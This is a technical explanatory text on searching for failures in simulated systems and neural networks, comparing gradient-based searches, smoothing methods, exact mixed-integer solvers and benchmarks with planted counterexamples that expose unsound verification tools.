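In another example, a ball strikes a bar that turns on a pivot, and the aim is to transfer as much angular momentum to the bar as possible. The first-order gradient led the search to more and more extreme hits until the ball missed the bar, and the search could not recover from there. The zeroth-order search settled on a hit some distance from the edge because some of its noisy samples had already missed.

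The other tasks involve longer simulations. In a pushing task with 200 time steps, one block has to push another to a target, and a simulated spring represents the contact between them. The first-order search did better with a soft spring, but the zeroth-order search did better when the spring was 100 times stiffer, because stiff contact greatly increased the variance of the first-order estimate. In a friction task, the first-order search progressed faster at first but then slid the object off its support. In a tennis task with 21 controller parameters, the first-order search produced a controller that still missed many balls, while the zeroth-order search found one that returned them.

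They also simulated a double pendulum, which is a chaotic system. As the simulation got longer, the variance of the first-order estimate overtook that of the zeroth-order estimate. This can happen even when the smoothed function has a gentle slope. Metz and colleagues likewise point out that even when averaging can make a chaotic system's loss smooth, averaging the exploding gradients still gives an estimate with enormous variance.

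The variance of the zeroth-order estimate does not depend on how steep the margin is. Suh and colleagues derive an upper bound that grows instead with the number of noise variables. If noise acts directly on d disturbance parameters and the changes in margin never exceed M, the same argument gives

variance ≤ M²·d / (N·σ²)

For the drone swarm's 1,280 parameters, with M = 1 and σ = 0.1, reducing this bound to 1 takes 128,000 simulations for a single step of the search. The bound may be far too pessimistic for a particular system, but it shows why engineers are reluctant to give up simulator gradients altogether.

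### Combining the two estimates

Suh and colleagues propose a weighted average of the two estimates:

α × first-order estimate + (1 − α) × zeroth-order estimate

The obvious way to choose α is to minimise the variance. If v₁ and v₀ are the observed variances of the first-order and zeroth-order samples, this gives

α = v₀ / (v₀ + v₁)

An estimate with a lower variance thus gets more weight. This works well when the variances are accurate, but in the ramp example a batch that misses the ramp has v₁ = 0. The formula then gives α = 1, which puts all the weight on the wrong estimate.

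Their method therefore adds a limit on how far the combined estimate may be from the truth. Let D be the distance between the two estimates, ε a bound on the likely error of the zeroth-order estimate, and γ the largest error that the user will accept. The weight must satisfy

ε + α·D ≤ γ

If the minimum-variance weight breaks this limit, the method reduces the weight to (γ − ε)/D. If ε alone exceeds γ, the method uses only the zeroth-order estimate.

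Suppose that, in the ramp example, the first-order estimate is 0 and the zeroth-order estimate is −4, with ε = 0.5 and γ = 1. The largest permitted weight on the first-order estimate is 0.5/4, or 0.125, so the combined estimate is −3.5, which is close enough to the true slope to send the search in the right direction.

The combined estimator avoided the first-order estimator's failures in the ball, pivot, friction and tennis tasks. It also converged slightly faster than the zeroth-order estimator in the friction and tennis tasks. In the pushing task, it moved towards whichever estimate worked better for the given spring.

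The guarantee depends on ε being a valid bound, and in practice Suh and colleagues calculate ε partly from an educated guess about the largest possible deviation, which they acknowledge is not entirely rigorous. Even a perfect estimate of the smoothed gradient would only improve a local search, which could still stop at a local minimum of the smoothed margin.

### Is bias the main obstacle?

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, ask whether empirical bias is what holds gradient methods back. They first repeated the earlier experiments with the original code and confirmed that the bias was real. Near collisions, minimum-variance weighting relied too heavily on first-order gradients, and optimisation stalled in the friction and tennis tasks, as it did with the first-order estimate alone.

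But they found Suh and colleagues' remedy hard to use. The tolerance γ had to be 0.005 for one task and 100 million for another. Some of that range reflects the different scales of the gradients, but a user still has to find a suitable value for each task. With few samples, ε becomes so large that the method discards first-order gradients even when they work well, as happened in the soft pushing task with three samples.

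Onoda and colleagues propose a different test, which compares how much the function values vary with how much the gradients vary. On a smooth function, values can differ widely between samples only if the average slope is steep or the slope changes from place to place. The test, written for the margin, is

v₁ + allowance for sampling error ≥ 2(1 − c)·(variance of m)/σ² − 2·(length of the mean gradient)²

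The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how far the function may depart from a quadratic shape. If the inequality holds, the method uses minimum-variance weighting. Otherwise, it uses the zeroth-order estimate alone.

In the braking example at φ = 0.5, about half the samples have a margin of 0.5 and half have −0.5, so the variance of m is 0.25. With σ = 0.1 and c = 0.3, the right-hand side is 35. All the gradients are zero, so v₁ is zero and the test detects the jump. At φ = 0, however, probably no sample crosses the jump, so both sides are zero and the inequality holds. The test can detect a jump only if samples fall on both sides of it.

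With c fixed at 0.3, this method matched or outperformed the earlier one on the repeated tasks, and results were much the same for any c between 0.1 and 0.9. The new test also needs fewer samples. In a simple linear problem with 128 parameters, the older test's statistic needed about 65 times as many samples for the same relative precision. This comparison covers only the precision of the tests, not the speed of the whole optimisation.

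Their results for stiff pushing suggest that variance is the problem. They had expected the stiff contact to bias the first-order gradients, but both methods produced weights close to the minimum-variance ones and optimised successfully. Suh and colleagues had also attributed the difficulty in that task to variance.

Onoda and colleagues then used three standard robot-control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, moving a one-legged Hopper, and moving a four-legged Ant. To make the contacts harder, they increased contact stiffness tenfold for the Ant and fiftyfold for the Hopper. They also introduced a version of minimum-variance weighting that calculates a separate weight for each time step and each component of the robot's action. It measures the variances across simulations that run in parallel, so it needs no extra runs.

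This version earned the highest reward on both walking robots. On the Ant, the zeroth-order and first-order estimates each did poorly alone, and even ordinary minimum-variance weighting did clearly better. On the Hopper, the zeroth-order estimate beat the first-order one. If missed jumps had been the main obstacle, some value of γ should have let Suh and colleagues' method beat ordinary minimum-variance weighting, but values from 10 to a million gave it no consistent advantage on either robot. Onoda and colleagues conclude that variance, not empirical bias, is the main problem in these tasks.

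This conclusion rests on a detector that they describe as noisy and difficult to tune. They did not run their improved test on these robots as a separate method, so they have not ruled out that better detection would help. The evidence about the new weighting is also less clear than it seems. The main text presents the weighting as working without detecting jumps, but the pseudocode in the appendix sets the first-order weight to zero wherever the new test rejects it.

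Their finding may not carry over to falsification either. A walking robot earns a reward averaged over many episodes, so a controller can score well even if its gradients miss some jumps. A falsifier may need to cross one particular jump to find the only failure. High variance also gives some warning, because repeated estimates disagree. Empirical bias can produce a series of identical estimates that are all wrong, so it is more likely to cause false assurance, even if it is less common.

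### Smoothing by formula

Smoothing the kinks that minima and maxima leave in the margin requires no random samples. For their spacecraft plans, Dawson and Fan replace each maximum of n numbers with the log-sum-exp function:

smooth max(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1/k) · log(e^(k·x₁) + … + e^(k·xₙ))

The smooth minimum is −smooth max(−x₁, …, −xₙ). The constant k controls the sharpness, and both functions approach the exact ones as k grows.

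The size of the error follows from the sum inside the logarithm. If the largest number is x, the sum is at least e^(kx), because it contains that term, and at most n·e^(kx), because no term is larger. Taking logarithms and dividing by k gives

max ≤ smooth max ≤ max + log(n)/k

min − log(n)/k ≤ smooth min ≤ min

With 1,000 time steps and k = 10, the error can therefore reach log(1,000)/10, or about 0.69. It is largest when all the numbers are equal.

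The smooth minimum never exceeds the true minimum, so it makes an "always" requirement look harder to meet. If a vehicle keeps a constant margin of 0.5 for 1,000 steps, the smoothed margin is −0.19, which falsely indicates a violation. One run with the exact formula would reveal the error.

The smooth maximum is never lower than the exact maximum, so it makes an "eventually" requirement look easier to satisfy. If a vehicle has to reach its goal at some point but has a margin of −0.5 at every step, the exact margin is −0.5 and the vehicle fails, but the smoothed margin is +0.19. A search that relied on the smoothed margin would reach a counterexample and count it as a pass. When a requirement nests minima and maxima, the smoothed margin can be too high or too low.

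The size of the error also depends on units, since k multiplies the margin. In the aviation example, the flight that broke the separation rule had a margin of −10, the larger of −50 and −10. With k = 0.01 per foot, the smooth maximum of those two numbers is +41, so the flight would appear to satisfy the rule comfortably.

Increasing k reduces the smooth minimum's error, and k = 691 keeps it below 0.01 for 1,000 time steps. The gradient gives each step a weight proportional to e^(−k·xᵢ). When k is large, almost all the weight falls on the worst step, and the function bends sharply where a different step becomes the worst. The curvature there grows in proportion to k, so a more accurate approximation can make the optimisation problem poorly conditioned.

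Log-sum-exp also leaves the simulator unchanged, so if a collision makes the vehicle's path jump, the smoothed margin still jumps. Suh and colleagues discuss smoothing the dynamics analytically too, for example by softening contacts. The search then runs on a slightly different physical system, and the first-order estimate can still have high variance if the approximation stays stiff.

### How averaging can hide a failure

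Randomised smoothing can remove a failure from the margin altogether. Let the margin be 1 everywhere except in a window 0.02 wide, where it is −1. With σ = 0.1, a noisy sample taken around the centre of the window lands inside it with a probability of about 8%. The smoothed margin there is

0.92 × 1 + 0.08 × (−1) = 0.84

This is the lowest value of the smoothed margin anywhere, so a search that returned it would make an unsafe system look comfortably safe. An average is never lower than its lowest input, so the minimum of the smoothed margin cannot show the full severity of such a failure.

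The smoothed margin is still a good guide to where the failure is. It slopes down from both sides to its lowest point at the centre of the window. A zeroth-order search that starts close enough can follow the slope, and a single run of the original simulator then gives the true margin of −1. The exact gradient is zero at every starting point outside the edges of the window.

This guidance weakens quickly as parameters are added. If the failure requires each of ten parameters to be within such a window, a noisy sample taken around the centre has about a one in 100 billion chance of hitting the failure. The smoothed margin then differs from 1 by about 2 × 10⁻¹¹, which no realistic number of samples could detect.

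Checking only the final point on the original system is not always enough. Consider a margin with an edge, like the one in the pivot task:

m(φ) = 0.4 − φ, for φ below 0.5

m(φ) = 1.4, for φ from 0.5 to 1

The system fails when φ is between 0.4 and 0.5, just before the margin jumps up. With σ = 0.1, the minimum of the smoothed margin is at about φ = 0.31, because closer to the edge too many samples cross it. Suh and colleagues count this distance from the edge as a benefit when designing a controller, since a good design should tolerate small errors. It is a drawback when searching for failures, because the original margin at φ = 0.31 is +0.09 and checking only that point would miss the failure.

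The individual samples provide better evidence than their average. About 15% of the noisy samples taken around φ = 0.31 fall between 0.4 and 0.5, and each of them is a counterexample. A zeroth-order search has already simulated these points, so it should record the lowest original margin among all the samples within the allowed limits. It can also run an ordinary gradient search from its final point. In this example, following the slope from 0.31 leads directly to the failing region, provided the steps are short enough not to jump over it.

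The choice of σ balances accuracy against the reach of the search. In the window example, reducing σ to 0.01 lowers the smoothed margin at the centre to about −0.37, which reveals the failure, but gives the search no guidance from more than a few hundredths away. Increasing σ to 0.5 extends the reach but raises the smoothed margin to 0.97. A search can start with heavy smoothing and reduce it in stages, as Suh and colleagues suggest for smoothed dynamics. Each candidate still has to be checked in the original simulator against the exact safety requirement.

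## Comparisons with exact solvers

To measure how often gradient searches miss failures, a tester needs the right answers from another source. An exact solver can supply them for small neural networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared the results of such a solver with those of PGD on the same image classifiers.

### Encoding a network for a solver

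A mixed-integer linear program consists of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Most of a ReLU network fits this format, because each layer computes weighted sums before it applies its ReLUs. The limits on each pixel also fit, because they are linear inequalities. Only the ReLU, y = max(0, z), needs rewriting.

Suppose that z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Tjeng and colleagues add a variable a that can only be 0 or 1, and describe the ReLU with four inequalities:

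y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·a

y ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z ≤ 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. The solver looks for values of the variables that satisfy every inequality and give a wrong label a higher score than the right one. Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, no allowed change to that image can make the classifier mislabel it.

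Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. Their network has one input x, two ReLUs and two labels. One of the ReLUs adds equally to both labels' scores, so it cancels out of the margin, which is

m(x) = 1 − 3·max(0, x − 1)

Let x range from −1 to 2. The ReLU's input z = x − 1 then lies between −2 and 1, and a counterexample needs y to be above 1/3. With a = 0, y is 0, so there is no counterexample. With a = 1, y equals x − 1, so every x above 4/3 is a counterexample. A gradient search could easily miss these counterexamples because the slope is zero for every x below 1. A search that starts in that two-thirds of the range never moves and returns a margin of 1.

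With many ReLUs, trying every combination of zeros and ones would take far too long. The solver therefore starts by letting each a take any value between 0 and 1. This gives a linear program, which is quick to solve, and its lowest margin is never higher than the true worst case. If that margin is positive, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks one variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and repeats the calculation in each. It can drop a branch once that branch's lowest margin is positive.

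In the example, narrowing the range of x to between −1 and 1.2 makes u equal to 0.2. Then y cannot exceed 0.2 for any value of a, so the margin is at least 0.4 and the solver does not need to branch.

### What limits the size of the network

The problem is NP-complete, so some networks will be too hard for any solver, but the total number of ReLUs is a poor guide to which ones. A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the allowed limits is always on or always off, so it needs no extra variable. Tjeng and colleagues find these cases by calculating bounds on every ReLU's input. They start with interval arithmetic, which passes the lowest and highest possible values from layer to layer, and use slower linear programs only where the sign is still uncertain. They also drop any label whose score can never be the highest.

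They compared two networks that classify handwritten digits and have the same 4,804 ReLUs. One was trained to minimise a provable upper bound on the worst-case loss. It averaged 121 undecided ReLUs per image, and the solver took an average of 3.5 seconds per image. The other was trained on counterexamples found by PGD. It averaged 546 undecided ReLUs, and the solver took an average of 136 seconds, even with a limit of 20 minutes per image.

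The largest network had 107,496 ReLUs, about 1,900 of them undecided, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. However, this network mislabels 73% of its test images without any attack, and the solver does not need to search those.

An exact solver that runs out of time can find fewer vulnerable inputs than PGD. When Tjeng and colleagues replaced their commercial solver with a slower free one, it found that 3.50% of the digit images were vulnerable or already misclassified, while PGD had found 4.11%. The free solver left almost 4% of the images undecided, and counting those as safe would have given false assurance.

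Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, found an exact solver too slow for a photograph classifier with 1.8 million neurons. These timings are now out of date, as newer tools, which are compared in an annual verification competition, can handle larger networks. The comparisons with PGD do not become outdated in the same way, since a proof about a particular network stays valid.

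The encoding also requires a system built from linear pieces. The drone swarm's margin depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix, which cannot be encoded this way, so all the exact figures below are for image classifiers.

### How many counterexamples PGD misses

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, used the same solver on smaller networks, with a time limit of an hour per image and a cluster of 1,000 machines. The table lists the cases from both papers in which the solver reached a definite answer for every test image. All the networks classify handwritten digits, with pixel brightness from 0 to 1. The limit in the table is the most that any pixel may change, and the percentages are the shares of test images that the network gets wrong.

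| Network | Limit | No attack | PGD | Exact | Vulnerable images missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Convolutional, 4,804 ReLUs | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| Fully connected, 400 ReLUs | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
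| Fully connected, 200 ReLUs | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 10% |
| Fully connected, 200 ReLUs | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 12% |
| Fully connected, 200 ReLUs | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 12% |
| Fully connected, 200 ReLUs | 0.4 | 67.97% | 81.85% | 83.17% | 9% |

The first five rows come from Tjeng and colleagues and the last four from Salman and colleagues. The last column is calculated from the others and leaves out images the network gets wrong without an attack. In the first row, for example, 2.49% of all images are correctly labelled but vulnerable. PGD found counterexamples for 2.22% and missed 0.27%, or about one in nine of the vulnerable images.

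PGD underestimates the error in every row. In the convolutional networks, PGD misses a larger share of vulnerable images as the limit grows. This does not happen in the 200-ReLU networks, so a larger limit alone cannot explain the trend. Each row also comes from a separately trained network, so it is hard to separate the effect of the limit from that of the training.

To see which images PGD misses, Tjeng and colleagues found the smallest change that produces a counterexample for each vulnerable image, then checked whether PGD succeeded from a single random start. PGD nearly always succeeded when the smallest change was far below the limit, but its success rate fell sharply when that change was close to the limit. They expected this pattern because when the nearest counterexample is barely within the limit, the failing region and its basin usually take up little of the allowed set.

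They also point out that someone could exploit the pattern by training a network so that many of its counterexamples lie just inside the limit. The network would look robust under PGD but remain vulnerable. A tester without a solver could get some warning by rerunning PGD with a slightly wider limit. Counterexamples just outside the original limit would show which clean results deserve the least trust, though they would not prove that others exist inside it.

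The table covers only networks that are easy to verify. Eight of its nine rows use the training method that minimises a provable bound, and the ninth uses training on PGD's counterexamples with an added penalty on large weights. Exact figures are missing for normally trained networks. For one of these, with 200 ReLUs and a limit of 0.05, both PGD and the solver found an error of 53.37%, but the solver could not rule out an error as high as 94.04%. PGD may therefore have missed counterexamples for anywhere from none to about 40% of all test images.

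### One missed counterexample

Gowal and colleagues give an example of PGD missing an adversarial change to an image. They tested a small convolutional network on a handwritten eight, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.1. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, but the network still classified the image as an eight under the worst change PGD found. An exhaustive search found another change, within the same limit, that made the network classify the image as a two.

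Projection can cause a miss of this kind when the counterexample is in a corner of the allowed set. Take two pixels whose changes, φ₁ and φ₂, must stay between −0.1 and 0.1, and let the margin be

m = 0.19 − φ₁ − φ₂ + 5·|φ₁ − φ₂|

The lowest margin is −0.01, at the corner (0.1, 0.1), and only points very close to that corner fail. Suppose a search with step size 0.005 is at (0.1, 0.08). The slopes there are 4 and −6, so the step leads to (0.08, 0.11), and projection brings it back to (0.08, 0.1). At that point the slopes are swapped, so the next step leads to (0.11, 0.08), and projection returns the search to its starting point, (0.1, 0.08).

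The search will bounce between these two edges for as long as it runs, with a margin of 0.11 each time. Reducing the step size to 0.0002 would let it get close enough to the corner to reach a margin of about −0.005.

Gowal and colleagues used the same PGD settings to test networks trained with a method based on interval arithmetic. For digits with a limit of 0.1, PGD gave an error of 2.11%, and the solver proved that the true error was at most 2.23%. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 10.34% and 14.88%. The second difference may overstate how many failures PGD missed, because the researchers counted an image as vulnerable whenever the solver ran out of time. Even so, PGD with 200 steps and 10 restarts could have missed many failures.

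### What explains the gap

A better attack can remove the causes of some of these misses. In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) identify three such causes in ordinary classifiers and propose a remedy for each.

One cause is a loss that is almost zero. If the correct label's score is 20 higher than that of the only other label, the cross-entropy loss is about two billionths, and rounding errors can make its gradient useless. Large weights alone can produce such a lead without making the network more robust. Lee and Chandrakasan remedy this by aiming the attack at the second most likely label, whose loss is large and therefore has an accurate gradient. In one photograph classifier, this reduced robust accuracy under PGD from 6.26% to 0.10%. Minimising the margin between the scores directly would also avoid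 the problem, because the margin's slope does not shrink as the margin grows.

ReLUs that switch on or off during a step are another cause. The gradient includes only the ReLUs that are on at the current point, so it becomes inaccurate when a step switches others on. In one network, a single large step switched 7.7% of the ReLUs and changed the result of 20.6% of the max-pooling units, which pass on the largest of several inputs. The remedy is to calculate the gradient as if smooth functions had replaced these units. This form of smoothing cannot hide a failure, because the attack still tests every image on the original network.

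Lastly, some networks only look robust because the attack takes too few steps. Lee and Chandrakasan trained one with an increasingly strong penalty on large weights. Its robust accuracy was 7.11% after five steps of PGD but less than 0.1% after 100. To save steps, they start the search in a direction in which the gradient changes quickly. Estimating this direction takes two extra gradient calculations, but with the same total of five, robust accuracy fell to 4.82%, or to 3.60% with a different estimate of the direction.

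They then tested how much of the gap between PGD and a solver these remedies would close. The next table gives robust accuracy for four networks, all trained to have a provable bound. For the last three, they compared PGD only with the lowest accuracy the solver's results allow. Tjeng and colleagues' counterexamples also give the highest possible accuracy, so the final column shows a range.

| Images and limit | PGD | PGD with remedies | Solver |
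|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.4 | 54.96% | 54.09% | 52.40% |
| Digits, 0.3 | 78.96% | 77.35% | 75.81–75.88% |
| Photographs, 2/255 | 51.76% | 51.18% | 49.80–50.16% |
| Photographs, 8/255 | 23.49% | 22.86% | 22.40–22.71% |

The remedies lowered robust accuracy by between 0.58 and 1.61 percentage points. In the first row, where the solver's figure is exact, they closed about a third of the gap and left 1.69 points unexplained. In the second row, they closed about half the gap. The remedy for switching units produced most of the improvement on digits, and the remedy for near-zero losses produced most of it on photographs. Lee and Chandrakasan accept that there may be other causes or better remedies. Local minima and bouncing between edges are obvious candidates for other causes, since none of the remedies is designed for either.

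Tjeng and colleagues' largest gap was at a limit of 0.4, where their PGD attack missed 9.76% of all test images. In the first row, PGD with five random starts missed only 2.56% before any remedy, on a network trained by the same method for the same limit. The networks are not identical, but the difference suggests that a stronger attack would have found many of the counterexamples that theirs missed.

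### A small average gap and a wrong verdict

The solver's counterexamples are consistent with the tightly clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found. Their conjecture covers only attacks that rely on gradients. Even their 100,000 random starts per image would have a 90% chance of missing a basin that occupies one millionth of the allowed set.

PGD can therefore be wrong about a particular image even when the average gap is small. In the first row of the solver comparison, robust accuracy is 95.89% under PGD and 95.62% under the solver. A researcher comparing two training methods could reasonably ignore a difference of 0.27 points, but it means that PGD missed a failure on 27 of the 10,000 test images.

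How far to trust a clean result depends on what share of the images that survive PGD are actually vulnerable. With a limit of 0.1, 27 of the 9,589 surviving images are vulnerable, or about 0.3%. With a limit of 0.4, 976 of 6,078 are vulnerable, or 16%. A robust accuracy figure does not give this share, because calculating it requires the exact answer.

Averages are even less useful for a system such as the drone swarm. A classifier's robust accuracy combines thousands of separate searches, so a few misses barely change it. But an engineer checking one flight plan has a single allowed set and a single true worst case, and if the search misses a failure, the conclusion that the plan is safe is wrong.

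### Gradient search inside a complete tool

Gradient search does not have to give false assurance if another method is used to establish safety. For example, Anderson and colleagues' tool, Charon, first uses gradients to look for a point with a negative margin, and stops if it finds one. Otherwise, it tries to prove that the whole region is safe.

For the proof, Charon uses abstract interpretation, which encloses the allowed inputs in a simple shape, such as a box, and tracks that shape through the network. The final shape contains every output the network can produce from those inputs, and usually some it cannot. If the margin is positive throughout the final shape, the region is safe. If not, the failure may be real or come only from the extra outputs, so Charon splits the region in two and starts again on each half.

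The one-input network shows how the parts work together. Suppose the gradient search starts at x = 0, where the slope is zero, and returns a margin of 1. For x between −1 and 2, max(0, x − 1) is between 0 and 1, so the margin could be anywhere from −2 to 1 and the proof fails. The tool then splits the range at 0.5. In the left half, the ReLU is always off, so the margin is 1 and that half is safe. In the right half, a gradient search from the midpoint, x = 1.25, finds a slope of −3 and moves to x = 2, where the margin is −2.

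Splitting helps both methods because a smaller region gives the search fewer places to get stuck and the proof a tighter shape. Charon uses a policy learned from earlier verification problems to choose where to split and which kind of shape to use. One of the policy's inputs is the point where the gradient search stopped, so an unsuccessful search still helps guide the proof. On a set of several hundred problems, Charon solved 2.6 times as many as ReluVal, another verification tool, and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex.

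A poor gradient search can slow such a tool down, but it cannot make the tool report an unsafe network as safe. Charon can still report a safe network as unsafe, because it guarantees only that a reported counterexample is within a small tolerance δ of being a real one. Running the network on that input will show whether it fails.

For Salman and colleagues' 200-ReLU network with a perturbation limit of 0.1, PGD finds that 13.39% of the images are vulnerable or already mislabelled. A linear program that replaces each ReLU with a looser set of inequalities proves that another 82.76% are safe. That leaves 3.85% for the exact solver, which finds counterexamples for 1.06% and proves the other 2.79% safe.

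The results are much less favourable for a network of the same size trained on PGD's counterexamples. With the same limit, PGD and the linear program leave 45.73% of the images undecided. The exact solver still cannot settle 18.12% after up to an hour on each image.

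## Tests with planted counterexamples

An exact solver can supply the right answer only for small piecewise-linear networks. A tester can also get the right answer by planting a failure, that is, by building a system that fails under a chosen φ, and then check whether a search finds it. Confirming the failure takes one run at that φ, so the approach also works for large networks and simulators. The one-parameter margin with a narrow dip at φ = 9.5 was a small test of this kind.

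The drawback of planted failures is that their designer decides how hard they are to find. The solver comparisons used failures that training had left by accident, so they measured how often PGD misses such failures in those networks. Easy planted failures are good for testing attacks, because a search that misses an obvious failure will probably miss subtle ones too. Hard ones are good for testing proof tools, because a failure known in advance can show that a tool wrongly reports a network as safe, even when no attack can find a counterexample.

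### Training a network around a known failure

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is a set of 26 small two-label classifiers built as hard cases for testing proof tools. Each classifier is trained on only 20 inputs. Each input is a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1, with a random label. A disturbance may change each number by at most 0.2 or 0.5, depending on the classifier.

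Ten of the 20 inputs have a planted counterexample, a randomly chosen disturbance φ* under which the classifier should give the wrong label. Each of the 75 components of φ* has at least 98% of the largest permitted magnitude, so φ* lies near one of the allowed set's corners, of which there are about 4 × 10²².

Training then has two conflicting aims. The classifier has to give the wrong label at φ* and the right label everywhere else within the limits. For the first aim, training minimises a penalty, which in terms of the margin is

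max(0, m(φ*) + 0.01)

If the correct label scores 1.200 at φ* and the wrong one 1.205, the margin is −0.005 and the penalty is 0.005, so training continues to lower the margin. Once the wrong label leads by 0.01, the penalty is zero and the pressure stops. (The formula as printed uses the correct label's score at the undisturbed input, which would not by itself guarantee a wrong label at φ*. In the event, the classifiers mislabelled all 260 planted points.)

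The more usual cross-entropy loss would keep widening the wrong label's lead, making the counterexample easier for an attack to find. Zhou and colleagues compared the two losses on four versions of one network, training each version five times. On average, attacks missed at most 1.2 of the ten planted counterexamples in each version trained with cross-entropy, and between 5.8 and 10 in each version trained with the capped penalty.

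For the second aim, they used adversarial training. In each of 5,000 training rounds, PGD searched for the worst disturbance of every input, with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps, and training then corrected the classifier's answer there. Correcting the answer at one disturbance often reopened a failure at an earlier one, so they trained on the disturbances from the latest 300 rounds together. When they used only the latest round, as in ordinary adversarial training, no planted failure stayed hidden.

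This procedure removes the failures that PGD can find, while the penalty at φ* preserves the planted one, so the resulting network is fitted to the weaknesses of that particular search.

### Screening the planted failures

After training, Zhou and colleagues attacked every input again with AutoAttack and with PGD, running 5,000 PGD steps from each of 1,000 random starting points. The PGD attack takes five million gradient steps per input, more than 200 times as many as one attack during training. They kept a planted counterexample only if neither attack found a failure within the limits around its input.

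Each of the 26 models had ten planted counterexamples, and verification missed 206 of the 260. It missed at least seven of the ten in 22 models, and four, one, one and none in the other four.

Another kind of search might still find the hidden counterexamples. Some proof tools found a few by dividing the allowed set into smaller regions and examining each one. For example, α,β-CROWN found the only hidden counterexample in one network and, judging by the published averages, three of the ten in another.

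To see why the attacks failed, Zhou and colleagues measured how far the hidden counterexamples were from the nearest point that the classifier labels correctly. The average distance was 0.00026 in one model and 0.00073 in another, where the limits on each input number were 0.5 and 0.2 respectively. If a failing region in the first model extended no further than 0.00026 in any direction, it would fill about 10⁻⁸² of the allowed set, and random testing would have almost no chance of hitting it.

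They conclude that closeness to the boundary makes the counterexamples hard to find. The measurement alone does not establish this, because a point can be close to the edge of a large failing region that any attack would find. They also did not report these distances for the planted failures that the attacks found. The comparison of the two losses is better evidence, because the losses produced planted failures of different depths and the attacks missed the shallow ones far more often.

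The screening proves that a network can withstand five million gradient steps around an input and still fail at a known point nearby, so the deception Tjeng and colleagues warned of is possible. A buyer who tests a supplier's network only with gradient attacks therefore has little protection against a supplier who wants to hide a failure.

But the screening does not show how often such failures arise by accident. PGD misses every counterexample in the finished benchmark because Zhou and colleagues discarded the 54 cases in which an attack succeeded. The figure of 206 out of 260 measures how well their planting method works. It also comes from tiny networks trained to memorise random labels, using a procedure that nobody would use for an ordinary classifier.

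The ten inputs per model without a planted counterexample cannot give the missing rate either. The attacks found no counterexample around any of these 260 inputs, but proof tools could prove only some of them safe. On the networks with three convolutional layers, the best tool proved 20% safe. Any input not proved safe could still have an unplanned counterexample near it.

### Wrong proofs of safety

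An unsuccessful gradient search misleads only someone who treats its positive margin as proof, but a faulty proof tool returns a false conclusion. One valid counterexample would expose the error, but people usually look for counterexamples with gradient search. If that search also fails, there is normally no known correct answer to check the proof against.

Zhou and colleagues cite an example from the 2023 edition of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural-network proof tools. No participant found a counterexample in one set of image classifiers, and the tool Marabou reported every case as safe. The organisers later traced Marabou's result to a fault in how it used an external solver.

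Planted failures let Zhou and colleagues check such claims directly. They gave Marabou and three other tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT, 100 seconds per input. The table shows how many hidden counterexamples each network contained and how many of them the tools wrongly declared safe. Where there are two numbers, the first is from a run that split the problem by neuron states, and the second is from a separate run that split it by input ranges.

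| Network | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Marabou 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs | 9 | 9 and 6 | 9 and 3 | 0 |
| Tanh activations, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the software library they use to calculate bounds. An average-pooling layer slides a small window across its input and averages the numbers inside. The library's code treated the window as always moving by its own width, and gave wrong bounds without warning when it did not. The library's developers fixed the bug after receiving the test cases. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause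 is unknown.

Comparing tools is a weak check when they share a library, as α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT do. An engineer who ran both on the second network would have seen them agree and could have mistaken this for independent confirmation.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false claims, but this is weak evidence that they are sound, that is, that they never declare an unsafe system safe, because a tool that times out on every input also makes no false claims. Neither tool proved any input safe on the average-pooling or tanh networks, even among the inputs with no planted counterexample, and neither supports the vision transformers.

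Zhou and colleagues also inserted bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to see how large an error has to be before the benchmark detects it. One bug shrank the permitted disturbances and the bounds inside the network by a fixed percentage. The planted failures lie in the outermost 2% of the permitted range, so shrinking it by slightly more than 2% excludes them. But neither tool made a false claim until the bug shrank everything by at least 26%, and in one network almost 50%. Another bug skipped a random share of the branches in the proof, and neither tool made a false claim until it skipped at least 38%. Below these levels, the tools were unsound but could not finish a false proof in time. A tool that passes the benchmark could therefore still have a serious bug.

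### Known answers in the verification competitions

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, although the organisers usually do not know the right answer. If two tools give different answers, the one reporting that the property fails must produce a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, a false proof earns 10 points.

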